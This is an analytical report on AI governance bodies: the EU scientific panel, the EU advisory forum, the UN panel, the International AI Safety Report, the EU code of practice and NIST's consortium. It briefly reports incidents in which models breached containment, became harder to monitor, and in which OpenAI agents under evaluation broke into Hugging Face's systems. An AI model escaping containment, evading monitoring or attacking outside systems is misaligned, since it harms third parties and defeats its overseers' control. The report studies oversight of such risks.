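The regulation also does not expressly require the AI Office to explain why it closed an alert. This is a strange omission, because the office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's requests for information. Members can ask the Commission to demand a company's documents if the documents are necessary for a task and a third of the panel agrees. Requiring the office to give reasons for closing alerts would make it much harder to ignore one quietly.

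### What the scientific panel has done so far

Before the panel had any members, Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, called it one of Europe's most influential digital governance bodies (Zenner 2025, *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*). The panel has had its clearest influence so far without issuing an alert.

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which companies had lost control of their models. Members then contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked the companies to report all cases in which models had breached containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed.

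The Commission has not said which questions came from the panel, but one may have been about monitoring. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor, a subject the panel had discussed on 9 October. However, the AI Office may have been planning to ask about this anyway, and may even have put it on the meeting's agenda.

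In this case an alert would have added little, since the incidents were already widely known. The power to issue alerts matters more when the panel knows something the AI Office doesn't, or when the office would rather not act.

The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. It was still working out the scope of its first projects, which include evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control.

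### The EU's advisory forum

The EU also has a forum that advises the Commission and the AI Board on the AI Act as a whole. Its 174 members were chosen from more than 700 applications, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*. The forum represents interests as well as expertise. The Act requires the forum's membership to be balanced between commercial and non-commercial interests, and between small firms and other businesses, according to SpringLex (2024), an unofficial copy of the Act. Five public and standards bodies have permanent seats, including CEN and CENELEC, which are writing the European standards.

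The forum's members serve for two years and give opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them. They cannot issue qualified alerts. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum*, the forum must publish an annual report, so outsiders should at least be able to see what it worked on.

The forum was slow to start. In April 2026, seven months after applications closed, a group of civil society organizations and researchers complained to the Commission about the delay. In their letter, published by the European nonprofit ECNL (2026), they said that the AI Office had not given them enough information despite several requests. The Commission announced the members on 1 June, but this did not resolve the complaint about transparency.

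ECNL then objected to the balance of the membership. In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*, it counted 36 members from organizations registered as nonprofits, about a fifth of the total. This is a rough measure of non-commercial interests, since the count may leave out universities and public bodies, and some nonprofits are trade associations. But it suggests that groups defending the public's rights could easily lose a vote.

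At the forum's second meeting, on 16 November 2026, members adopted rules of procedure and elected a non-commercial co-chair, who works for the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, and a commercial co-chair, who works for Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that members also discussed AI companions and AI agents, on which the AI Office might want advice.

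### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. More than 2,600 people applied in an open call of about five weeks, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They serve until February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. No country has more than two nationals on the panel. The members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

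Members of the UN panel must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, but they may work for AI companies. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, counted four members whose main jobs were at large US technology firms (Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). The EU panel's rules would probably have excluded all four. These members may know things about how companies build models that no academic knows, but it is still uncomfortable that a tenth of the panel works for the industry it assesses.

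The panel controls its own text. UN staff organize the work and help in other ways when the panel asks, but the UN does not review or approve the findings, and governments don't approve them either. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a larger role for governments in the negotiations over the panel, and richer countries opposed it.

In return for this freedom, the panel can describe risks and evidence but cannot prescribe policy. It presents an annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting that cannot make binding rules either.

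The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). It can also publish short briefs on subjects it chooses. The first, published on 21 September, was about AI agents that, while OpenAI was evaluating them, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel concluded that stopping those agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. It did not predict a severe loss of control, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

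### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report. Writers draft its chapters, and outside reviewers and an advisory panel comment on them. Researchers can't apply to join the panel, because governments and international bodies nominate its members.

A government's nominee can point out that a draft misdescribes a country's policy or ignores research published in another language. The independent experts decide how to respond, so governments can influence the draft through the advisory panel but can't veto it.

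The latest edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026, and no government has to respond to it. The report and the UN panel on AI now do similar work, and the same person has a leading role in both. This should help them avoid contradicting each other by accident, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

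| Body | Who chooses the members | Who controls the text | What must follow | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Advisory Committee | Secretary of Commerce | The members, by vote | Nothing | Unclear |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission, after an open call | The panel, though the Commission appoints the authors of requested advice | The AI Office must process a qualified alert and decide whether to act | Active, planning its first projects |
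| EU advisory forum | European Commission, after an open call | The members | Nothing | Active, choosing subjects |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The panel | Presentation of the annual report to a UN meeting | Active, with its first full report due in 2027 |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments and international bodies nominate the advisory panel | The independent experts | Nothing | 2026 edition published |

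### Arguments about independence

The most detailed criticism of the UN panel comes partly from Virginia Dignum, who served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it. A week after the panel's preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not shown that it was independent. The preliminary report named its funders, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not how much each gave or on what conditions. It also contained no declarations of the members' interests. The critics said these omissions were not evidence of undue influence, but left readers with no way to check for it.

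They also thought the report hid disagreement. The panel noted that no member endorsed every point, but did not say who disagreed about what. Although the panel warned that developers often assess the safety of their own systems, it relied heavily on developers' evidence about what those systems can do.

The UN says that members serve in a personal capacity, disclose their interests and need no approval for their findings. It repeated the last point in September, after the criticism appeared. That point is a good answer to the worry that governments might rewrite the text, as they can with the UN climate panel's summaries, which they approve line by line. The UN's position doesn't answer the complaint about members' interests, because disclosing interests to the UN doesn't make them public. The EU has published declarations for all 60 of its experts, including Bengio, so the UN could presumably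 do the same for its 40 members.

Oweke sees the opposite risk, that a completely independent panel might produce excellent reports that no ministry reads, because governments are more likely to use findings from a body that listens to them. The climate panel's approval process is slow, but it means that governments have accepted the summary before it is published, whereas the UN's AI panel has to persuade them afterward.

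The panel's breadth may also make it hard to agree on anything definite. Amandeep Gill, the UN envoy whose office coordinates the secretariat, responded to this concern by pointing out that scientists from rival countries cooperated during the Cold War (UN News' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026)). His example doesn't address the critics' objection that the panel agreed too smoothly.

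Members have spoken mostly about the substance of their work. In April 2026 Menna El-Assady, an assistant professor at ETH Zurich, told UN News (2026) that the panel was not treating AI only as "a mathematical or algorithmic field" and wanted to keep people central to decisions. Tucker and colleagues thought the July report gave more attention to advanced AI and catastrophic risks than to the everyday harms of existing systems. They asked the panel to explain how it ranks its subjects, a request that seems reasonable whatever the right ranking is.

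### How much work it is

Members have published little about their workload, but the schedules give some idea of it. The UN panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report 120 days later. In that time, its 40 members, working in different time zones and meeting mostly online, also had to work out their own procedures, because governments had been unable to agree on detailed ones. The climate panel, by comparison, takes six or seven years over each assessment.

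Publishing quickly leaves outside scientists less time to find mistakes, and the UN panel's short briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, according to Oweke. But the panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident would have been of little use to governments if it had come out in 2032. The panel published it as an unedited advance version as world leaders gathered in New York.

Nobody has shown that the brief changed what a government did. The EU panel met to discuss similar incidents 18 days later, and its members may well have discussed the brief, since Bengio belongs to both panels. But the incident was famous by then, and the meeting would probably have happened without the brief.

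The EU panel's members have to prepare for meetings, comment on documents and meet deadlines, mostly without pay. They are paid for writing advice that the AI Office has requested, but unfortunately the regulation doesn't provide for pay when they write alerts on their own initiative, which is the panel's most independent work.

### Contributing without a seat

Researchers who want to join either panel will have to wait. The EU panel's current term ends in mid-2028. The last call for applications opened almost a year before the appointments, so the next might open in mid-2027, though the Commission can also renew existing members. If a member leaves, the Commission can choose a replacement from a reserve list of qualified applicants from the last round. The UN panel's members serve until February 2029.

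For most people, publishing a useful paper is a better way to contribute. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report both summarize existing research, so their writers need good studies to cite. Independent measurements should be especially welcome, given the complaint about developers' evidence. For example, a university laboratory could repeat a company's published test of a model and report whether it gets the same score. The paper has to be public before the writers finish drafting, so researchers may need to post a preprint instead of waiting a year for a journal.

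Outsiders can also give evidence more directly. The chair of the EU panel can ask the secretariat to organize a hearing on a particular subject if at least three members want one. The panel gathers evidence from stakeholders at the hearing, and the secretariat must publish who took part and the hearing's conclusions. The UN panel can consult outside experts informally, and the EU's advisory forum can invite them to meetings. Outsiders have no right to a reply through any of these routes.

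A researcher who discovers a serious risk in a model does not have to wait for a hearing to report it. An alert can include information that the panel gathered itself, so the researcher can send evidence to the AI Office or to a panel member who works in the field. The evidence should identify the exact version of the model, describe the test well enough for someone to repeat it, and explain why the risk would affect the EU. The member may not be able to tell the researcher what happened next, because panelists sign a declaration of confidentiality.

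## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's code of practice is closer to law than most outside advice on AI, because a company can follow it to show it is obeying the AI Act. Independent experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants. The companies that build the models also had separate workshops with the drafters, and two campaign groups have argued that this helped the companies weaken the text.

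### What the AI Act requires and what signing gains

The Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The European AI Office's *Call for expression of interest* (2024), which invited people to help write the code, summarizes these duties. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give certain information to businesses that build on its model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source providers are exempt from some of the documentation duties.

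Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must also evaluate their models, attack them to look for weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents.

The Act leaves much of the detail open, including how a company should test a model and when the results are good enough. The code fills in this detail in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

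Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and prove its compliance in some other way. The European Commission has promised that, for companies that sign, it will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code.

If the AI Office asks how a company checks whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, a company that signed the code can show that it did what the code describes, but one that didn't sign has to persuade the office that its own method is adequate, without knowing in advance what the office will accept. A harmonised standard would offer more protection than the code because following it creates a presumption of conformity.

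### Who took part and who wrote the text

Applications to help draft the code were open from 30 July to 25 August 2024, when much of Europe was on holiday. Academics needed relevant expertise but no connection to the EU, and they took part as individuals. This made the drafting process much easier to join than the NIST consortium, where a researcher's employer has to sign a contract.

The conditions were stricter for organizations. Companies needed existing or planned operations in the EU. Civil-society groups and rights holders' associations had to be present in the EU and represent a wider group of people. A photographer worried about AI companies copying photographs could not join alone, and the AI Office advised people in that position to work through an association. Participants were unpaid.

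Nearly 1,000 participants attended the online opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission's timeline of the drafting. The AI Office had held a separate public consultation, which drew more than 430 responses.

There were four working groups, and participants could join as many as they liked:

- transparency and copyright
- identifying and assessing systemic risks
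- reducing systemic risks by technical means
- risk management and governance inside companies

Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs wrote the code. Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist, and Alexander Peukert, a copyright scholar, led the group on transparency and copyright, and Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures. Three members of the European Parliament had earlier questioned the timing of the appointments and the chairs' international expertise, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

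The chairs had far more control over the wording than any member of the NIST consortium has over a NIST guideline. They were unpaid, and the AI Office warned them to expect weekly work and some intensive periods, so each chair needed another source of income. They could not have any financial interest that might affect their independence.

The chairs were not independent of the Commission. The Commission's AI Office chose them, oversaw the process and proposed the list of risks they started from. Together with the AI Board, it would also judge whether the finished code was adequate. If it was not, the Commission could write common rules itself, so the chairs had to produce a code that the Commission would accept.

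### Three drafts in four months

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Opening meeting |
| 23 October 2024 | First workshop for model providers |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 18–22 November 2024 | Working group meetings, then a meeting of all participants |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, with a survey for comments |
| Weeks of 13 and 20 January 2025 | Working group meetings, then provider workshops |
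| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| Weeks of 17 and 24 March 2025 | Working group meetings, then provider workshops |
| 10 July 2025 | Final code |

Under the original plan, participants could comment during the working group meetings or in writing within two weeks. This was a short period for a text with legal consequences. NIST allowed 45 days for comments on its first voluntary guideline on misuse.

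The schedule also left the chairs little time. The second draft came out 35 days after the first, and the first two weeks were set aside for comments. If each of the 1,000 participants had sent two pages on the first draft, 13 people would have had three weeks to read 2,000 pages and rewrite the code.

The AI Office planned for contractors to help with administrative tasks such as "consolidating inputs". Some such help was probably unavoidable, but it can affect the result. If a contractor summarizes 50 comments as one request for "more flexibility", the chairs may never learn that three of the comments described a serious flaw in a test.

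According to the European Commission's *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the chairs wanted measures to be proportionate to the risks and simpler for small companies. They also wanted to balance clear requirements against the flexibility to adapt as technology changes, a concern the Commission reported again when it published the third draft. This balance is difficult because a rule that names a particular test is easy to enforce, but the test may soon become outdated as models advance. Asking for "appropriate" tests instead would make the rule last longer, but it would also let a company choose a test that its model is likely to pass.

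The AI Office planned to finish the code in April 2025, but the final version came out on 10 July, 23 days before the Act's rules on general-purpose models began to apply. The chairs published no further draft in the four months after the third, so most participants saw the last changes too late to comment on them.

### What happened to fundamental rights

The list of systemic risks determines what companies must look for in their most advanced models. Under the AI Act, systemic risks can include harm to public health, safety, society as a whole or fundamental rights, such as protection from discrimination.

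The first draft of the code listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, along with others such as cyberattacks and loss of control. In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination to a separate list of risks that companies only had to consider.

The drafters argued that a general-purpose model has many uses its developer doesn't know about, so the businesses that build products with it should be responsible for human rights violations. Human rights and other civil-society groups criticized this as a "downgrading" of fundamental rights, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

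The drafters' argument is reasonable when a bank uses a model to decide on loans, since the developer may not know the bank is a customer. It is weaker if the model itself gives lower ratings to job applicants with foreign names. Every employer that uses the model to sort applications could then have the same problem, and the developer is best placed to find it.

The final code is a compromise. Companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Fundamental rights are not among them, but companies must also use factors set out in the code to identify other risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic".

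One of these factors is whether a risk grows as models become more capable. A company could leave discrimination off the list by arguing that a weak model can be just as biased as a strong one, though a company that takes the problem seriously could include it. The civil-society groups therefore won a procedure that may lead companies to assess discrimination but doesn't guarantee it.

The Commission may be stricter than the code. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published when enforcement began, lists "threats to fundamental rights" beside the four named risks as examples of what providers must address. This is only a news announcement, but it suggests that a company would be unwise to ignore such threats.

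It is unclear whether companies persuaded the chairs to demote discrimination. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Meta called the text "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper in early 2025, between the second and third drafts. The timing is consistent with company influence, but the chairs also had their own reason for the change.

### The dispute over provider workshops

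On 30 April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence on politics, published an investigation of how the code was drafted. They concluded that tech companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules on advanced AI, as Euronews (2025) reported. They accused companies including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI of having privileged access, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*.

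Model providers had more access. They could attend the ordinary meetings and also workshops with the chairs in every round of drafting. The first workshop took place three weeks before the first draft came out. The Commission named that workshop and the public consultation as the basis for the draft in its press release, which theinternetofthings.eu reposted as *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*.

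The Commission had explained its reasons before the investigation. Its *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) described providers as the main addressees of the code, the companies that would have to follow it. The AI Office also promised to make minutes of the workshops available to all participants. The Commission does not seem to have published a detailed reply to the groups' findings.

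Its explanation gives good reasons for holding such meetings with providers, but not for holding them only with providers. Chairs who don't know how a company tests its models might write a rule that nobody can follow, and some companies will discuss their methods more freely without competitors or critics in the room. But a group that represents musicians also has information the chairs need, such as how its members find out that a company has copied their work. Minutes help, but somebody who reads them a week later can't correct a misleading claim during the discussion.

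It is harder to show that the workshops changed the code. The campaign groups relied on interviews and lobbying papers, which are good evidence of who met the chairs and what companies wanted. To prove influence, they would also need to show that the chairs changed a particular rule because a company asked them to.

Companies also had a source of power, largely outside the workshops, that no academic or civil-society group could match. They could refuse to sign the code, which was voluntary and would achieve little without the main companies. The AI Office planned to let providers say at the closing meeting whether they expected to use the code. A chair who wanted a strict rule on outside testing had to consider whether it would lead a large developer not to sign.

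The groups also objected to the consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the drafting. In June 2025 they prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, alleging that the consultancies had conflicts of interest (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, Euronews, 2025). The groups said the Commission had failed to respond when they raised the matter (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025). The complaint matters because the consultancies were due to compile other people's comments, although a conflict of interest would not prove that anyone had distorted them.

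### How participants and critics judged the process

Some of the sharpest criticism concerned the months after the third draft. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (30 June 2025), Nemitz and Oueslati accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the process neared its end. Paul Nemitz teaches law, and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, a nonprofit that supports AI regulation. Access would have been particularly valuable then because other participants had no new draft to respond to.

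Rights holders were disappointed too. At the end of July 2025, a large coalition of organizations representing authors, performers, publishers and other creative workers and businesses complained that the code and the Commission's related documents did not address the main concerns they had raised during the drafting.

Meta, by contrast, refused to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta evidently didn't get everything it wanted, but its refusal doesn't refute the campaign groups' claim that the workshops gave companies privileged access, because a company can win concessions and still want more.

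Complaints from both sides are poor evidence that the code was a fair compromise, because each side had reason to complain whatever the chairs wrote. Comparing the drafts gives better evidence, and it shows that civil-society groups lost ground on fundamental rights and recovered only part of it.

### Who signed

The first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, had 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha (Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025)). By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 full signatories, including all seven of those companies and Anthropic. The Commission did not explain the difference there.

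Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Being able to sign a single chapter made it easier for xAI to accept the safety rules, but it also let the company avoid the copyright chapter, which mattered most to rights holders.

Meta was the best-known company that had refused to sign the code. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either, according to the March 2026 version of the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Their absence is a weakness, because researchers who improved the safety chapter did not necessarily change what these companies do. The AI Act still applies to any of them that offers a general-purpose model in the EU.

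### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the AI Office could not penalize companies for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has also been able to demand information, evaluate models and require companies to reduce risks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For models that were already on the market when the rules began to apply, enforcement can begin in August 2027.

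The office's evaluation unit had only 36 people just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Independent experts can help with model evaluations, and a regulation in force since 10 August covers how the Commission selects them (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

Companies were preparing too. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code. This shows that the company acted as though it would be held to the code, although its own account can't establish that it was following every measure.

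The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, access for outside evaluators, companies' responses to outside safety recommendations, and monitoring of models after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted companies that had not published the required form on their training data or had ignored informal copyright questions. Rights holders may therefore gain more from enforcement than they did from the drafting of the code.

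The code may also be turning into a benchmark for companies that didn't sign it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, concluded in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects providers either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. His work lets him see how the office deals with providers, but it also gives him an interest in persuading companies that they need legal help. If he is right, a sentence that a researcher got into the code could affect non-signatories such as Meta as well as signatories such as OpenAI.

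Public warnings have become stronger. On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

According to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests.

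The case could expose a gap in the law. The incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption applies to them. The 2024 call for participants had described the exemption as covering models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they go on the market. A company might therefore argue that an unreleased model was outside the Act when it attacked somebody, though this would be harder to argue if customers were already using the model. The chairs could not have settled this in the code, because a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's scope.

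The Commission does not appear to have fined any company under these rules as of early December 2026. In its requests, it questions companies about subjects the code covers, such as outside evaluation. It will take longer to find out whether the code has made any model safer.

### How the code can change

Under the AI Act, the AI Office must encourage reviews of codes of practice, particularly as new standards appear. A harmonised standard for general-purpose models could eventually replace much of this code.

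The interpretation of the code can change without an amendment. The companies that signed it have set up the Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. If they agree with the office that a certain kind of test is sufficient, that agreement could matter as much as a new sentence in the code. Academics and civil-society groups could take part in working groups during the drafting, but they have no equivalent place in the taskforce.

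Researchers can still influence how the AI Office reads the code by publishing good analysis. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a commitment on who inside a company is responsible for risk. The code divides this responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For example, the manager who launches a model might own its risks, while a separate team monitors them, internal auditors check that team's work, and the board oversees everyone.

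The report compares the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a checklist. A researcher could do the same for outside evaluation by working out how many days and what kind of access an evaluator needs to find a dangerous capability. The code asks companies to give evaluators appropriate access and enough time, so the AI Office could compare a company's answer with a well-supported number.

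## What happens when the convening government changes course

The EU's code of practice helps companies comply with a law that the European Commission cannot repeal by itself. The NIST consortium was less protected from political change because NIST founded it to help carry out an executive order, which a new president can revoke alone. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. NIST kept the consortium but has since changed its name, its purpose and the expertise it asks for.

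### From Biden's order to the March 2025 amendment

NIST announced the consortium three days after President Biden signed the October 2023 order, and said the project served the order's "priorities and taskings". The announcement listed nine jobs for members, including guidance on red-teaming, tools for authenticating digital content, and research on how people make sense of AI. The order also required companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the government, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

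Republicans had promised to repeal the order. In their 2024 platform, quoted in The National, they argued that it "hinders AI innovation" and imposes left-wing ideas on the technology. They wanted AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing".

Revoking the order did not close the AI Safety Institute, the NIST office that then housed the consortium. But a month later, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. It was targeting employees still in their probationary period, who included most of the institute's staff, as Meyer (2025) explained in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that closing the institute would not make American companies more competitive. Jason Green-Lowe of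 the Center for AI Policy warned that the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI.

The institute stayed open, possibly in part because of the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. At his confirmation hearing, Lutnick had praised NIST's scientists and said he wanted "light-touch" AI standards that the rest of the world would follow, an aim that still requires people who can measure AI systems.

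In March 2025 NIST amended the members' agreement, removing "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills that members might bring. Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that by April, Trump's directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners. Whitford thought this raised questions about how Republican priorities could shape NIST's evaluations of powerful systems, but added that tension between science and politics was not new at the agency.

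The administration explained its reasons more fully that July. Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots show partisan bias, which it defined to include diversity, equity and inclusion. He said the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality", according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025). In its AI Action Plan, published the same day, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. A commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, compared this to censorship.

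Trump and the researchers who objected both wanted AI to be fair, but they meant different things by "fair." In machine-learning research, fairness usually concerns whether a system treats groups of people differently, for instance by rejecting qualified women more often than qualified men. The administration was mainly worried about political views that developers had trained into chatbots.

The administration has a reasonable argument that a measurement agency should stay out of political disputes, and "responsible AI" is vague enough to cover almost anything. The argument is weaker for "AI fairness", because much of that field is measurement. Whether a face-recognition system misidentifies one group more often than another is a factual question, and NIST published a large study of it in 2019.

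NIST's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The stated aim was to support American innovation in commercial AI while keeping the systems secure. A critic writing for Tech Policy Press thought the new center was more interested in making other countries follow American rules than in working with them, but conceded that the old institute had also served American dominance.

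### The relaunch and the change to "super intelligence"

The consortium did little in public for the next year, apart from a classification of agent tools that NIST published in August 2025. NIST created the consortium's current application page in December 2025, five months before inviting anyone to apply, so it seems to have been planning a relaunch for some time.

On 29 May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name, saying the new name reflected the group's "newly expanded goals". The main new goals were innovation and adoption, including promoting the use of American AI systems.

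This gives the consortium two jobs that could conflict. Good measurement can help adoption, since a hospital is more likely to buy a system that has passed a credible test. But if a test shows that popular American systems are unreliable, publishing the result would hurt adoption, at least for a while. NIST has not explained what the consortium would do in that case.

The next change came on 29 September, when Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Trump says the technology will eclipse the Industrial Revolution and has asked Congress to put the new term into law (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition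 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. The State Department has applied the new term even to emails and job titles, but DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* that the department is not changing legal language or historical records.

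NIST now asks for expertise in "Super Intelligence Metrology". The new term is confusing because AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. NIST means the measurement of AI in general, so someone who tests ordinary chatbots can still apply.

NIST has also rewritten the consortium's purpose twice. In 2023, members were to develop methods that would promote the "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". In May 2026, according to NIST's official notice, the aim was to promote "the development and use of AI". By October it was only to promote "the development of super intelligence". The first revision dropped "responsible", "safe" and "trustworthy", and with them any suggestion that some AI might not be worth promoting. The second may only have been an edit for length.

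### What NIST dropped and what it kept

| Expertise NIST requested in 2023 | On the application page in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI safety; trustworthy AI; responsible AI; AI fairness | Gone |
| AI red teaming | Gone, but "security vulnerabilities" is new |
| Human-AI teaming and interaction; socio-technical methodologies | Gone |
| AI metrology; AI governance; system design and development; system deployment; explainability and interpretability | Kept, with "super intelligence" in place of "AI" |
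| Data and data documentation; testing, evaluation, validation and verification; workforce skills; psychometrics; economic analysis | Kept |

The amendment of March 2025 accounts for three of the seven missing areas, but it is unclear when NIST dropped the other four.

The work has changed less than the list suggests. A red-teamer could apply under "security vulnerabilities", though that term poorly describes a weakness such as a model's tendency to encourage self-harm. NIST's AI center also still attacks models to test their safeguards, under separate agreements with companies.

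Some of the unwelcome words also remain in use. The consortium's BENGAL group, which works with an intelligence research agency, is looking for solutions to misinformation, and its full name begins with "Bias". The government evidently still cares whether models state falsehoods or reason badly when its own staff depend on their answers.

Work on measurement has continued throughout. Members were working on evaluation and documentation before the relaunch, and three of the new groups deal mainly with these subjects. NIST also restarted the group on chemical and biological security. Both parties support preventing biological weapons attacks, so this work was easier to defend than research on fairness.

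Other work has no obvious successor. One of the original five groups dealt with synthetic content, but none of the new groups is assigned to help people tell whether an image is real. The 2023 plan to study how people understand AI is also gone, though the group that labels data on AI's risks and impacts may continue part of it.

Suppose a university joined the consortium in 2024 to contribute research on fairness. Its contract is still valid if it signs the amendments, but the consortium no longer asks for fairness research. The researchers could propose a test of whether a medical model gives different advice when only the patient's name changes, and accurately describe it as evaluation. NIST might still say no, so they would be wise to have another way to publish the work.

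### A similar change in Britain

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 13 February 2025, a month before NIST's amendment. The institute gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office. The government also said it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*).

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, called the change a "logical next step" that would help the economy, and said that protecting citizens was any government's main job. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security "from the start". This was only partly true, because the previous government had also asked the institute to study AI's effects on society, such as bias in systems used by transport and emergency services, and the institute had invited grant applications on these subjects.

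Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research organization in London, objected that the change could leave "a whole range of harms" unaddressed. He said it was unclear whether anyone else would address them. When the article appeared, the government had not told Meyer who would monitor bias.

The British institute changed its name and narrowed its subject, but it still has a much larger budget than NIST's AI center. Researchers who studied discrimination lost a funder, while the change had little effect on biosecurity researchers.

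### Statute, contract or executive order

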